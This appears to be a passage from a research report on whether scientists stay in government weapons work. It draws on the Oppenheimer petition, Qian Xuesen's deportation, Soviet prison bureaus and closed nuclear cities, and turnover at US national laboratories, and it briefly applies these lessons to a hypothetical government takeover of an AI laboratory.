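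Scientists at Los Alamos protested before the final vote on Oppenheimer's security clearance. Fred Ribe, a physicist three years past his doctorate, sent a petition to nearly 3,000 mail stops around the laboratory. He had 282 signatures within a day and 492 by June 23, more than half the scientific staff, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Special Oppenheimer Issue* (1954). The laboratory now puts the total at 494. Jaeggli (2023) reports in *Those Who Believed in Oppenheimer* that over 80% of the Theoretical Division signed. The signers warned that the decision would "make it increasingly difficult to obtain adequate scientific talent in our defense laboratories."

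Neither account of the protest contains evidence of an exodus. Scientists told Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, that the hearing had created a "very grave morale problem", but Jaeggli mentions no resignations. Ribe rose to lead a division and stayed until 1977, and another signer, Harold Agnew, later became the laboratory's director. This evidence is fairly weak, because the Federation's newsletter came out too early to record departures and a history of a petition would not necessarily record every departure. Recruiting trouble is harder still to rule out, because people who quietly declined a job would not appear in these accounts.

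Scientists had understandable reasons to sign and stay. Oppenheimer had left the laboratory in 1945, so losing his clearance changed nobody else's daily work there. Ribe risked punishment as the organizer, but each extra name made it harder to single anyone out. Resigning would have been a far greater sacrifice and would not have restored Oppenheimer's clearance. Other weapons laboratories worked under the same commission and security rules, so anyone who wanted to escape them had to change fields. The signers could also expect more attention as weapons scientists than as former ones. Strauss wrote to reassure them and later visited, but the commission did not change its decision, which the Energy Department vacated in 2022.

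Staff who stayed might still have become more careful about what they told the government. The American Physical Society warned that an adviser who feared later punishment might give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid". Strauss replied to Los Alamos that the commission did not want "yes men", but the scientists had just seen it remove a man partly because of his advice.

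Edward Teller testified at J. Robert Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing that one person's attitude could affect recruitment. He said that if people like Oppenheimer had given moral support to hydrogen bomb work in 1945, Los Alamos could have kept at least as many people as it struggled to recruit in 1949. He thought the bomb would then have been ready about four years earlier. Teller admitted that nobody could test this, and many of those people would have left anyway once the war ended.

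General Groves testified that, as he read the law, officials should refuse clearance to anyone who might be a danger, whether the chance was 5% or 10%, and give no weight to the person's past achievements or usefulness. If officials applied this rule to 100 scientists, each with a 5% chance of being a danger, they would remove about 95 harmless people to exclude about five dangerous ones. That could be worth doing if one spy can cause a disaster, but under Groves's rule officials would not consider the loss of the 95 at all. John McCloy, a former assistant secretary of war, took the opposite view at the hearing, arguing that the country was secure only if it had the best brains, and that too conventional an approach created a security problem of its own.

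### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-shen in older American sources) came to the United States from China on a scholarship in the 1930s. He became a leading aeronautical theorist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and did rocket research during the war. In 1945 the Army made him a temporary colonel and sent him to Germany, where he was one of the first to interview the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun.

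In the summer of 1950 the FBI accused Qian of being a communist and revoked his clearance. The case rested on friendships and social gatherings from his time as a graduate student in the late 1930s, according to Day's *A dragon in winter*, which draws on Iris Chang's 1995 biography. Suspicion had started when he asked to visit his elderly parents in China. Two weeks after the accusation he announced that he would return to China for good, and the FBI grew more suspicious when he packed his technical library. He then decided to stay and clear his name. Caltech hired a lawyer for him, and colleagues traveled to Washington to speak in his defense. The government never charged him, but it kept him under virtual house arrest for five years before deporting him in September 1955.

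Qian's intentions before 1950 are still disputed. In 1999 a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox reported that allegations of his spying for China "are presumed to be true." Chang found no evidence in his immigration file that he was a spy or a communist, and the library he tried to ship was unclassified. He had also visited China in 1947, with American approval, and come back. But Chang had neither his full FBI file nor access to Qian, and she admitted that she could not be certain why he had decided to leave. He most likely meant to stay until the government treated him as a traitor, but this is an inference from his behavior, and his sudden plan to leave for good fits more than one motive.

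The Cox committee also falsely claimed, six times in one chapter, that Qian had worked on the Titan intercontinental missile. The Air Force received authority to start the program in April 1955, when Qian had been without a clearance for almost five years, and it awarded the main contract in October, a month after he left. The claim came from a 1998 Defense Intelligence Agency briefing, since declassified, as Aftergood (2008) reported in *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret of Time Travel*. Day had guessed that careless committee staff made it up. The error matters because it suggests that Qian took a finished American design to China, when he mostly took expertise.

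In China Qian led the work on ballistic missiles, and Aftergood calls him the program's architect, but his departure from the United States does not by itself explain China's missiles. The country had no missile program when he arrived, and he first had to teach students basic aeronautical engineering. The Cox committee, which was trying to show that China had long relied on foreign knowledge and spying, credited Soviet assistance as well as Qian. Chang acknowledged that Qian's part in the missile and space programs was the largest gap in her knowledge. China would probably have built missiles without him, perhaps some years later, but historians know too little about his work to estimate the delay. The harm fell partly on the Soviet Union. Day notes that for several decades China aimed the missiles Qian had helped to build at that country.

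American officials justified Qian's long detention by arguing that his secrets would be out of date after five years. Day objects that Qian himself was far more important than any secret he knew. Five years might well make a particular design obsolete, but Qian could still train engineers and organize a new field of research. He was most valuable in a country where almost nobody else could do this. In American attrition figures, he would count as one departure, the same as any foreign graduate student who went home that year.

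## Soviet prison laboratories and closed cities

The Soviet government forced some of its best engineers to work, first in prison design bureaus and later, less harshly, in fenced towns that nobody could leave without permission. American officials, by contrast, held Qian Xuesen for five years but did not make him design missiles. Few people resigned from the Soviet bureaus or towns, but as at wartime Los Alamos, the low number of resignations is poor evidence that people wanted to be there. Scientists' choices after 1991 are better evidence, because the state lost much of its power to confine them at about the time it stopped being able to reward them.

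### Arrest and selection

A sharashka was a secret Soviet research or design bureau staffed by prisoners. These bureaus operated inside the Gulag, the labor-camp system, from 1930 until the 1950s, and the government picked their staff from camps and prisons, according to the encyclopedia article *Sharashka*.

The first targets were engineers trained before the revolution, whom the Bolsheviks called "bourgeois specialists". Engelsberg Ideas' *Russia's century of scientific autarky* reports that the secret police arrested 53 of them on charges of counterrevolution before the Shakhty show trial of the late 1920s. Twenty confessed, the court sentenced 11 to death, and the state shot five. In the 1930s the police arrested large numbers of physicists, chemists, biologists and geologists.

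Lateral's *Science in the Sharashki* presents the prison bureau as a deliberate solution to a staffing problem. The Bolsheviks distrusted the old specialists but needed their experience, so they accused the specialists of sabotage and put them to work under guard. This explanation fits the early cases better than the later ones. In January 1938 the state executed two leaders of the institute that was developing Soviet rockets, which is hard to explain if it wanted their skills. By then the police were probably arresting specialists for political reasons, and officials who needed them recovered some of the survivors.

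Andrei Tupolev was the Soviet Union's leading aircraft designer when the police arrested him in October 1937 and accused him of sabotage and spying. They later moved him to a bureau near Moscow for imprisoned aircraft engineers and asked him to list the specialists he needed. According to a colleague's memoir, he named only people he believed were already in prison, because he feared the police would arrest anyone else he mentioned. His team designed the Tu-2 bomber, and the government released him in July 1941, a month after the German invasion.

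Sergei Korolev, a rocket engineer, came closer to dying. The police arrested and beat him in the summer of 1938, and he spent months at a gold mine in Kolyma, in the far northeast, where he suffered from hunger and scurvy. In September 1940 he reached Tupolev's bureau. He later worked on rocket boosters for aircraft at another prison bureau, in Kazan, and the government freed him in 1944. In 1957 he led the team that launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

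A transfer from the Kolyma camps to a sharashka, or prison laboratory, meant survival. Prisoners had proper beds, adequate food and a warm room to work in. The writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who worked in one at Marfino, then on the edge of Moscow, called his novel about it *The First Circle*, after the mildest part of Dante's hell. The authorities could free a whole team after a successful design, or send anyone back to the camps, as they did with Solzhenitsyn in 1950.

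### Whether coercion worked

The case that coercion worked rests mainly on aircraft, which show that prisoners can do excellent engineering under guard. The Tu-2 was a good bomber, and so was the Pe-2, which grew out of a design by another imprisoned engineer, Vladimir Petlyakov. Soviet factories built thousands of Pe-2s.

It is much harder to argue that the prisoners did better work than they would have done if free. Tupolev designed record-breaking aircraft before his arrest and successful ones for decades after his release. The prison bureaus also relied on draftsmen who were not prisoners and on ordinary factories, so the prisoners did not produce all of the output.

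The famous cases are also unrepresentative, because they leave out engineers whom the state shot or worked to death before they could design anything. The sharashkas probably held hundreds of specialists at a time, or at most a few thousand, while the camps held well over a million people. Korolev lost more than two years between his arrest and his arrival at Tupolev's bureau. After the war, Soviet engineers began their long-range missile program by copying the German V-2. Germany had spent far more on rockets, which partly explains the Soviet lag, but the purge probably contributed too.

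Prisoners had motives besides fear. Many wanted to defeat Germany, and some were absorbed in the work. Tupolev and Korolev both kept working for the state after their release, although aircraft and rocket designers had no other employer. The historian Asif Siddiqi has studied the sharashkas as part of the longer history of Soviet technical specialists. In *Stalin's scientists* (2014), he complained that Western accounts of Soviet science suffer from a "simplistic dichotomy of good versus evil". His complaint seems right about the sharashkas, because the same engineer could be both a victim of the police and a willing contributor to the war.

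The kind of work also mattered, because officials could see whether a bomber flew and how far, even if a guard could not tell whether an engineer was thinking hard. Coercion is likely to work worse when nobody knows in advance what a good result looks like, since a researcher can withhold an idea without anyone noticing.

### Arzamas-16

Stalin's government used less violent methods with most of its nuclear scientists. In the 1940s and 1950s it built ten closed nuclear cities, where entry and residence were restricted. Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's security chief, is said to have chosen sites that were remote but near a railway (Flores 2004, *Proliferation Concerns in the Russian Closed Nuclear Weapons Complex Cities*). The cities did not appear on public maps, and each was named after a nearby town, with a postal number added.

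Arzamas-16, now called Sarov, dates from 1946 and housed the laboratory that designed the first Soviet atomic bomb. Many of its scientists were assigned there. The Soviet state chose university graduates' first jobs, normally for about three years, and the nuclear program could take the top graduates of the best universities.

Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who contributed most to the Soviet hydrogen bomb, recalled in his memoirs that he turned down two early invitations to do nuclear work before officials put him in a hydrogen bomb research group in 1948 without asking him. When his superior, Igor Tamm, objected to sending such a talented theorist to Arzamas-16, Beria overruled him by telephone, and Sakharov moved there in 1950.

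Barbed wire and guards surrounded the town, and many people in such cities never left them, according to the Nuclear Museum. That cannot have been usual for senior scientists, since Sakharov often traveled to Moscow. Soviet citizens needed the state's permission to go abroad, and officials routinely refused it to people who knew secrets.

In return, residents lived far better than their neighbors. Alexander Pikayev and Jon Wolfsthal's introduction to Tikhonov's *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (2001), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists higher pay, generally free housing and a much better choice of food and consumer goods. Legislation of 1945 aimed to make all Soviet scientists, not only those in closed cities, the country's highest-paid professionals, according to Government Executive's *Avoiding Armageddon* (1999). But shortages limited what money could buy, so access to a well-stocked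 shop could be worth more than a raise. Sakharov had saved 139,000 rubles, roughly a century of average Soviet wages, by the time he gave his savings away in 1969.

Physicists on the bomb program also had some protection from ideology. In 1948 Soviet authorities suppressed classical genetics in favor of Trofim Lysenko's theories, and a similar campaign threatened relativity and quantum mechanics. Physics escaped that suppression, and the organizers of a 1949 conference meant to condemn "idealism" in physics called it off. Physicists later said that Beria had asked whether the bomb depended on relativity and quantum mechanics and learned that it did, though they may have embellished the story.

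The geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky was both imprisoned and protected in this way. He nearly starved in a camp before officials brought him in 1947 to a secret laboratory at Sungul in the Urals. There, still a prisoner, he studied how radiation affects living things while free geneticists elsewhere were losing their posts.

### What held people and what only confined them

A measure confines people if they would leave as soon as the state dropped it, and holds them if they would stay anyway. Most of the arrangements at Arzamas-16 fairly clearly did only one of these, but two did both.

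| Arrangement | Confined or held | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned first jobs | Confined | Graduates had little choice for the first few years |
| Guards and passes | Confined | Residents needed permission to go |
| Bars on foreign travel | Confined | Foreign employers were out of reach |
| Pay and well-stocked shops | Held | Life was better than in other Soviet towns |
| Interesting problems and good equipment | Held | Few other places offered comparable work |
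| Protection from ideology | Held | Other institutes were more exposed |
| Housing | Both | Residents valued it and found it hard to replace |
| Secrecy | Both | It carried prestige, but unpublished work was hard to show to another employer |

The attractions of Arzamas-16 depended heavily on shortages elsewhere in the country. Few physicists would have stayed in a remote town for a flat and a supply of meat if both had been plentiful everywhere else.

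### Sakharov's dissent

Sakharov worked on the hydrogen bomb willingly at first, because he believed peace required a balance between the Soviet Union and the United States. His doubts began with the harm from radioactive fallout. In July 1961 he passed Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, a note arguing against a return to nuclear testing. Khrushchev told the assembled scientists that Sakharov should leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov then went back to work, and that October the Soviet Union tested the largest bomb ever exploded, which he had helped design.

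In Hirschman's terms, Sakharov used voice without a credible threat of exit. His value to the program let him say things that would have ruined a less important man, but it did not make officials follow his advice. In 1962 he tried and failed to stop a test that he thought duplicated another.

Andrei Sakharov left Arzamas-16 because the authorities removed him from classified work after his essay on peace and intellectual freedom circulated in secret and appeared abroad in 1968. When he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, they did not let him travel to Oslo. In 1980 they exiled him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, where he stayed until the end of 1986.

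His colleagues stayed after he left. This is weak evidence that they disagreed with him, since they had seen what happened to a man with the state's highest honors and could expect worse. When an organization's members cannot safely speak or leave, its staff records would look the same whether many of them dissented or almost none did.

### After 1991

State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, an account of a 2004 lecture. Wages arrived months late or not at all. The sociologist Theodore Gerber writes in a PONARS Eurasia memo that Vladimir Nechai, director of the country's second-largest nuclear research center at Snezhinsk, killed himself in 1996, when his employees had gone more than five months without pay and were "close to starvation". Widener (2001) reported in *Nuclear Cities Face Uncertainty*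 that the 760,000 residents of the ten nuclear cities relied on back gardens for food because the shops were often bare.

Estimates of pay vary widely. Government Executive reported in 1999 that many Russian scientists earned $7,000 a year, while Tikhonov found that over 62% of employees in the nuclear cities he surveyed earned less than $50 a month, or $600 a year. The two may have counted different people, and the ruble's collapse in 1998 cut the dollar value of Russian salaries. Tikhonov's figure is more direct evidence of pay in the nuclear cities.

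These years are a flawed natural test of what had kept people there, because the privileges almost disappeared while the controls only weakened. The cities kept their fences, and Yuri Yudin, a former Arzamas-16 scientist, said in Metro's *Bomb makers find new jobs* that nuclear experts "were, and still are, under constant supervision". The work also shrank because Russia needed fewer new weapons, so a physicist who left in 1994 might have been escaping control, looking for a wage or out of work.

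Most of those who left stayed in Russia. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, wrote that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen in Russian cities. He had been the first executive director of an international program meant to prevent such sales, so he had some reason to report success. Flores also expected that most people who fled the closed cities had moved within Russia, but she had no migration data for the cities.

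She compared 33 Russian regions instead, six of which contained the ten nuclear cities, and found that having a closed city made no significant difference to a region's net migration. This is a weak test. If 5,000 people left a closed city in a region of three million, the region would lose less than 0.2% of its population, a loss that ordinary migration could easily hide.

Few cases of emigration are known. In 1992 officials took a large group of missile specialists from the city of Miass off a plane in Moscow that was about to leave for North Korea. In 2001 Pikayev and Wolfsthal called this the only known attempt by a large group and knew of no concrete evidence of further emigration, even by individuals. Yet *Leftover nuclear nightmares* (2001), published in Dawn, reported that Pikayev told reporters in November of that year that, fortunately for the West, many scientists had left the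 closed cities. His two statements are difficult to reconcile unless the earlier one meant emigration to countries that wanted weapons.

Biologists were somewhat more mobile. About 300 former scientists of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organization, emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, according to a Pentagon adviser cited in *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology). Nobody knew how many had gone to countries seeking biological weapons. Igor Domaradskij, a former institute director, wrote that he was desperate for work in 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow.

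Experts could also pass on knowledge without moving. Parrish and Robinson (2000) argued that the problem was increasingly foreign specialists training at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a program for Iranian students at a technical university in St. Petersburg.

### What the weapons workers said they would do

Valentin Tikhonov, a Russian sociologist of migration, surveyed staff in five nuclear cities (Sarov, Snezhinsk, Seversk, Zarechny and Trekhgorny) and at three missile enterprises (in Miass, Votkinsk and Korolev).

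| Answer | Nuclear cities | Missile enterprises |
|---|---|---|
| Had to take a second job | 58% | 28% |
| Reported worse conditions since 1992 | 89% | 67% |
| Wanted to work abroad or emigrate | 14% | 25% |
| Most worrying answer | 6% would move to "any place at all" | 21% would work for another country's military industry |

Tikhonov asked the nuclear and missile workers somewhat different questions, so small differences between their answers mean little. Still, the nuclear workers were worse off on both measures of hardship but less interested in leaving the country, so hardship alone does not explain the wish to go abroad. The missile cities had always been more open, and their staff may have known more about other jobs. Nuclear workers may also have thought it pointless to want something the state would never permit.

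Carnegie concluded that a significant percentage of Russia's weapons experts might sell their services to countries seeking such weapons. The figures support a milder conclusion, since a physicist who wants to work abroad may well want to work in a country like the United States. Far fewer people also left than the survey answers would suggest. Sarov's weapons facilities had about 18,500 employees in 1997. If 14% had gone abroad, about 2,600 people would have left that city, and other governments would surely have noticed.

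Gerber and Deborah Yarsike Ball of Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, asked 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes more directly about working in countries such as North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Syria. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber 2005) reports that one-fifth said they would consider it. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less likely to consider it. Experience of weapons research made no difference.

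The survey left out the nuclear weapons laboratories, a large gap, because Russia's atomic energy ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes. It covered scientists whose fields could be relevant to weapons. Those who said they would "consider working" in Iran could have meant an ordinary university post. Most respondents approved of limits on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. Recruits at Los Alamos had similarly accepted secrecy while objecting to military rank.

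### What the science centers paid for

In 1992 the United States, Russia, Japan and twelve European countries set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which Schweitzer ran at first. It paid weapons scientists to do civilian research at their own institutes. People at the time called such centers technical "dating services" between Western grants and Soviet experts. The aim was to keep the scientists employed in Russia until the economy could offer them other work.

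Half of the scientists in Ball and Gerber's survey had received Western grants. Of these, 12% would consider working in one of the four countries, compared with 25% of those who had never received a Western grant. The Wilson Center account gives 21% for the whole sample, but two equal groups with these shares would average 18.5%. Missing answers or weighting could explain the gap, which is too small to change the conclusion.

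Ball thought that "the programs work", but the winners of Western grants may have differed from other scientists from the start, perhaps by being more talented, speaking better English and having more Western friends. The best comparison would be with scientists who applied and were turned down, but they made up only 12% of the sample, or about 72 people. The conference paper, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, reports that Russian grants, which also went to successful scientists, did not reduce willingness to work in rogue states. Talent alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, although Western contacts still could.

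The State Department's ISTC program also paid for the survey that evaluated its work. The program faced possible budget cuts and stood to benefit from findings that it had succeeded and that the danger remained, though this does not make the results wrong. The grants probably did change some scientists' intentions, but the number of departures they prevented is unknown because so few scientists tried to go to these countries even without a grant.

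Flores's conclusion seems to contradict this. In her regional data, higher incomes were associated with more people leaving, and she warned that raising incomes in the closed cities could backfire. She preferred investment in local industry. Both findings could be correct, because people need money to move, and a scientist who leaves loses a research grant at his own institute but keeps what he gained from a general rise in income.

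The United States tried that too, with poor early results. In September 1998 it began the Nuclear Cities Initiative with Russia to create lasting civilian jobs in the closed cities (GAO, *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, 2001). The program helped businesses there get access to more than $100 million in loans from a European development bank, but by April 2001 the bank had lent less than $1.5 million in the three pilot cities, according to NTI's *Russia's Ten Nuclear Cities*. Yudin, who by then ran a science center in Sarov, said the town had mathematicians and computer specialists, "but they're not entrepreneurs".

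Many scientists got used to competing for grants. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a later paper from the same survey of 602, reports that most held positive views of the new system. Younger scientists were more individualistic about the social responsibility of their work. A government's appeals to duty may therefore work best at retaining the scientists closest to retirement.

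### Mathematicians who were free to go

Mathematicians are a useful comparison because most knew no state secrets and could prove their ability with published theorems. More than 1,000 left the collapsing Soviet Union, and about 30% of them settled in the United States, according to NBER's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), a summary of research by the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran.

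Borjas and Doran used publications, citations and affiliations to compare American mathematicians whose fields overlapped heavily with Soviet research with those whose fields did not. They found that after 1992 the first group became less productive, produced fewer outstanding papers, and more often moved to weaker institutions or stopped publishing. The work of Soviet mathematicians who had emigrated to the United States roughly made up for the loss. American universities had gained some brilliant mathematicians, but the number of good jobs had not grown to match.

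Over 1,000 mathematicians emigrated, compared with 300 known biological weapons scientists and almost no documented nuclear weapons designers. These counts are not adjusted for the groups' very different sizes. Still, the order is what one would expect if secrecy and supervision kept people at home. It also fits a simpler explanation, that foreign universities wanted topologists and had no lawful use for bomb designers. Both factors probably contributed, since a career in secret research makes a scientist less employable elsewhere even after supervision ends.

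Not everyone who emigrated stayed in science. Many emigrants of the 1990s were willing to work outside academia, whereas Russian scholars who have moved to the United States more recently are not, according to CISRus' *Russian Scientists in the USA* (2025). Science lost as much when a physicist emigrated and became a programmer as when one stayed in Russia and became a trader.

### Free movement and rival employers

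Most of what kept Soviet staff in place has no equivalent in a country like the United States. An American government could not assign graduates to a laboratory or arrest engineers to make them work for it, and if it nationalized only one company, the staff could still move to rivals. Low attrition at Arzamas-16 is therefore almost no help in predicting whether staff would stay at a nationalized American company. China's current travel limits on some AI researchers are closer to Soviet practice.

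The attractions of the closed cities would be easier to reproduce in an American project than the confinement. A state laboratory with the most compute and the most interesting problems could keep scientists without confining them. But it would have to compete with rich private companies, whereas the closed cities only had to offer more than the rest of the Soviet Union.

Secrecy would make it harder for existing staff to leave as time passed, but it could also deter new recruits. Recruitment was a serious problem in Russia after 1991, though mainly because money was short. Pikayev and Wolfsthal worried as much about training and hiring the next generation of weapons experts as about losing the existing one.

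The Russian state also lost tens of thousands of trained people because it failed to pay them and had less work for them. An American takeover would be unlikely to leave researchers hungry, but a project that depended on yearly appropriations could still lose them to a pay freeze or a long funding gap. Private rivals could hire them within weeks, whereas many physicists at Sarov and Snezhinsk stayed through months without wages because they had nowhere better to go.

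## Staff turnover in US national laboratories and defense research

Staff at American weapons laboratories are free to resign, so their turnover is much better evidence of whether scientists stay in state-directed work than the records of a Soviet closed city. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia design the country's nuclear weapons. The government owns all three, but contractors run them and employ the staff. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, supervises the contractors. Staff seem to leave these laboratories at about the same rate as employees leave the federal civil service, and probably more slowly than they leave private firms, although the private figures are not closely comparable.

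### Attrition at the weapons sites

The latest detailed turnover rates come from *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024), a Government Accountability Office audit. They cover six NNSA sites, but the auditors numbered the sites instead of naming them, so readers can't tell which rates belong to Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia. A seventh site, which counts by calendar year, reported rates between 3.6% and 10.1% from 2018 to 2023. The seven sites are the three laboratories, three weapons plants and the Nevada test site, so the first six must include at least two of the laboratories.

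| Fiscal year | Lowest site | Average of six sites | Highest site | Energy Department | Federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5.5% | 7.6% | 11.2% | 8.4% | 6.7% |
| 2019 | 5.9% | 7.7% | 10.9% | 8.1% | 6.9% |
| 2020 | 5.4% | 6.2% | 6.9% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| 2021 | 5.6% | 7.3% | 10.4% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| 2022 | 9.0% | 10.6% | 12.4% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| 2023 | 5.3% | 6.8% | 8.2% | 7.4% | 6.5% |

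The averages give every site equal weight, although some are much larger than others. All the rates include retirements, which made up between a quarter and more than half of departures at the sites. At the 2023 average rate, that means roughly 3% to 5% of staff left for other reasons, including dismissal. This range is a better comparison for an AI company, where few employees are old enough to retire.

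GAO found no private industry that closely matches the NNSA contractors, so it used a Bureau of Labor Statistics category, professional and business services, for comparison. Yearly departures in that category were 58% to 65% of the workforce, compared with 32% to 41% in manufacturing. Some of the gap between these rates and the contractors' much lower ones arises because the private-sector figures count temporary and seasonal workers, whom the NNSA rates mostly leave out. When one contractor included its temporary staff, its rate more than doubled, to about 25%. The business services category also covers cleaners, security guards and staffing agencies. Private research laboratories may well have rates much closer to those of the weapons sites.

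The sites' turnover rates also followed the job market. Departures fell in 2020, when the pandemic made people reluctant to leave their jobs, and rose in 2022, after record numbers of Americans had begun to quit. Three of the six sites passed 11% that year, and one contractor treats anything near 10% as a warning. Government control stayed the same while turnover rose by 70% in two years and then fell back, so it cannot explain those changes.

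Staff turnover at NNSA's sites would probably have fallen in 2023 even if the agency had not let its contractors raise pay in the middle of 2022. NNSA officials credit the raises with the improvement. The raises may have helped, but the turnover figures are weak evidence that they did. Between 2020 and 2022, the sites' average turnover rate rose a little over twice as much as the federal rate, and in 2023 it fell a little over twice as much. This would be expected if weapons staff get more outside offers than other government workers and those offers decline when hiring slows.

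At a conference in early 2024, the directors of all three laboratories said they had brought attrition down (Ambrose 2024, *Nuclear Security Lab Directors Spotlight Workforce and Infrastructure Needs*). Thom Mason of Los Alamos said his laboratory's normal turnover was probably 800 people a year. *LANL Regular Employee Population and Demographics, FY15-21* (Daly, Moore and colleagues 2022) lists 9,677 regular employees in 2021 and a total workforce of 13,494, which also includes students, postdocs and contract workers. A loss of 800 would be 8.3% of regular employees or 5.9% of the total workforce. The laboratory was larger by 2024, so the true rate was probably somewhat lower.

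About 70% of Livermore's 8,800 employees have been there for ten years or less, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). Even a laboratory of constant size that lost and replaced a random 7% of its staff each year would have 52% in that group (1 − 0.93¹⁰). Livermore's growth of more than 3,000 people in the five years to 2024 explains much of the gap between 52% and 70%.

### Why people leave and why they stay

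NNSA does not ask its contractors for the results of their exit surveys, so most of the evidence about motives comes from managers. Managers at all six contractors told GAO that they had trouble competing on pay. One contractor said its base salaries were competitive, but it could not offer the bonuses and stock options that private firms do. Managers who want permission to pay more have a reason to stress pay, and people who resign may find it easier to mention a better offer than a bad boss. Still, the complaint is hard to dismiss because all six contractors made it.

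Bureaucracy makes the pay problem worse. NNSA must approve or review more than 40 kinds of personnel decision, and a request can pass through up to ten levels. The agency aims to respond within 60 days, but one contractor said a decision could take three to six months. That estimate cannot be checked because NNSA did not track its response times. Managers at Los Alamos had similar trouble with slow approval of raises in 1945.

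Housing also remains a grievance. Mason said Los Alamos had added a net 5,000 people in five years, all of whom wanted "someplace to live" and schools for their children. At Livermore, near San Francisco, the problem is rent. James Peery, then director of Sandia, blamed schools, crime and health care for departures from Albuquerque, where most of his staff work. Classified work also limits working from home, although nearly 4,000 of Sandia's roughly 14,000 employees had some agreement to do so.

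Officials in NNSA's nuclear nonproliferation office, whose staff are civil servants, said the workload made it hard to keep scientists, according to FEDmanager's *NNSA Must Budget for More Staff*. Each person who leaves adds to the work of the rest, so a short-staffed office can keep losing people even if nothing else about the job gets worse.

Security clearance delays mostly affect people who have not started work. Between 2018 and 2022, candidates accepted 80% to 93% of the contractors' offers, and those who declined mentioned slow hiring as well as pay and location. These rates leave out anyone who never applied because the process was slow or because weapons work requires American citizenship.

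There is less direct evidence about what makes people stay. In its annual report, Livermore credits a "shared sense of purpose", but most employers would say the same. Its equipment is a more convincing reason. The laboratory has El Capitan, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and the National Ignition Facility, whose lasers produced the first fusion reaction in a laboratory to release more energy than the lasers delivered. A physicist who wants to use either has to work with the government. But such equipment wears out. Peery said that Sandia was running its factory for radiation-resistant chips "to failure", and Livermore's director, Kim Budil, said the ignition facility desperately needed investment.

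The low attrition of 2020 suggests that job security matters when the economy is weak. The effect of pensions is harder to assess. Daly and colleagues found lower attrition among Los Alamos staff aged 35 to 50 than in other age groups. Pensions could explain this, since they discourage employees from leaving before they qualify and make leaving easier afterward, but so could mortgages and children in local schools.

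### New staff and rare knowledge

Attrition rates don't distinguish between the two kinds of people the laboratories lose. The first kind leaves after only a few years. Peery said Sandia's losses were concentrated among staff with three to seven years' service, and GAO had found high attrition among employees with less than five years at the Kansas City weapons plant. Losing these people is expensive because the employer has paid for their clearance and training, and they have just become fully useful. But it can replace them if it has enough money and time. Los Alamos hired 2,500 people in 2023 alone.

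Replacing someone with rare weapons knowledge is much harder. The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992, so a designer who was 30 at the last test turned 64 in 2026. These designers will retire even if they like their jobs and no private employer recruits them, and higher pay can only delay their retirement. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) calls lost experience difficult to replace. It also says that the same few experts have to train newcomers and do the current work.

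The laboratories have tried to pass this knowledge on. A federal law requires a program to transfer skills from one generation of weapon designers to the next. Livermore runs a nine-month course on explosives and related materials for newer staff, and more than 80 researchers had completed the first course by January 2025.

Some of this has evidently worked. In 2005 GAO warned that almost 40% of the contractors' critically skilled workers would be at or near retirement by 2015, yet the laboratories still maintain the stockpile. They had a decade's notice, however, and weapon designs changed slowly. An AI laboratory whose best researchers resigned after a takeover would have neither advantage. GAO noted in a later review that NNSA has not completed a full analysis of the scientific staff it needs, so it is hard to tell how much expertise the weapons laboratories lack.

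### The Defense Department's own laboratories

The Army, Navy and Air Force run their own laboratories, staffed mainly by civil servants. The ordinary federal pay scale suited these laboratories badly, and in 1980 the Navy began an experiment at China Lake and San Diego in California that replaced the scale's narrow steps with a few broad pay bands and tied raises more closely to performance. In 1994 Congress let other defense laboratories design similar systems, and later laws allowed them to hire many scientists and engineers without the usual competition.

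These powers address pay and delay, which NNSA's contractors also complain about. It is less clear how well they work. In 2018 federal auditors found that the laboratories used direct hiring heavily, and recommended that the department develop measures of its effectiveness. Faster hiring would not by itself show better retention, because the new recruits might soon leave. A sensible test would compare how long similar recruits stayed under the old and new rules.

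### The cuts of 2025

On February 13, 2025, the Trump administration fired many probationary employees, mostly recent hires, at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Managers had asked to exempt workers they listed as essential, but officials refused the vast majority of these requests, according to NPR's *Trump firings cause chaos at agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons* (2025). Many of those fired held the Energy Department's highest clearance. By late the next evening, the agency's acting head, Teresa Robbins, had canceled all but 28 of the dismissals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration tries to bring back fired nuclear weapons workers* (2025).

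Three government officials said up to 350 people had been fired, according to CBS News' *Trump administration fires and then tries to rehire nuclear weapons workers*, while the Energy Department said fewer than 50, mostly clerical staff. A letter that month from the National Nuclear Security Administration (2025) gave the number as 27. The department most likely counted only the people who were not reinstated. Robbins later told Salem (2025), in *Acting NNSA head says unfired employees have been contacted, returned to work*, that everyone else had come back.

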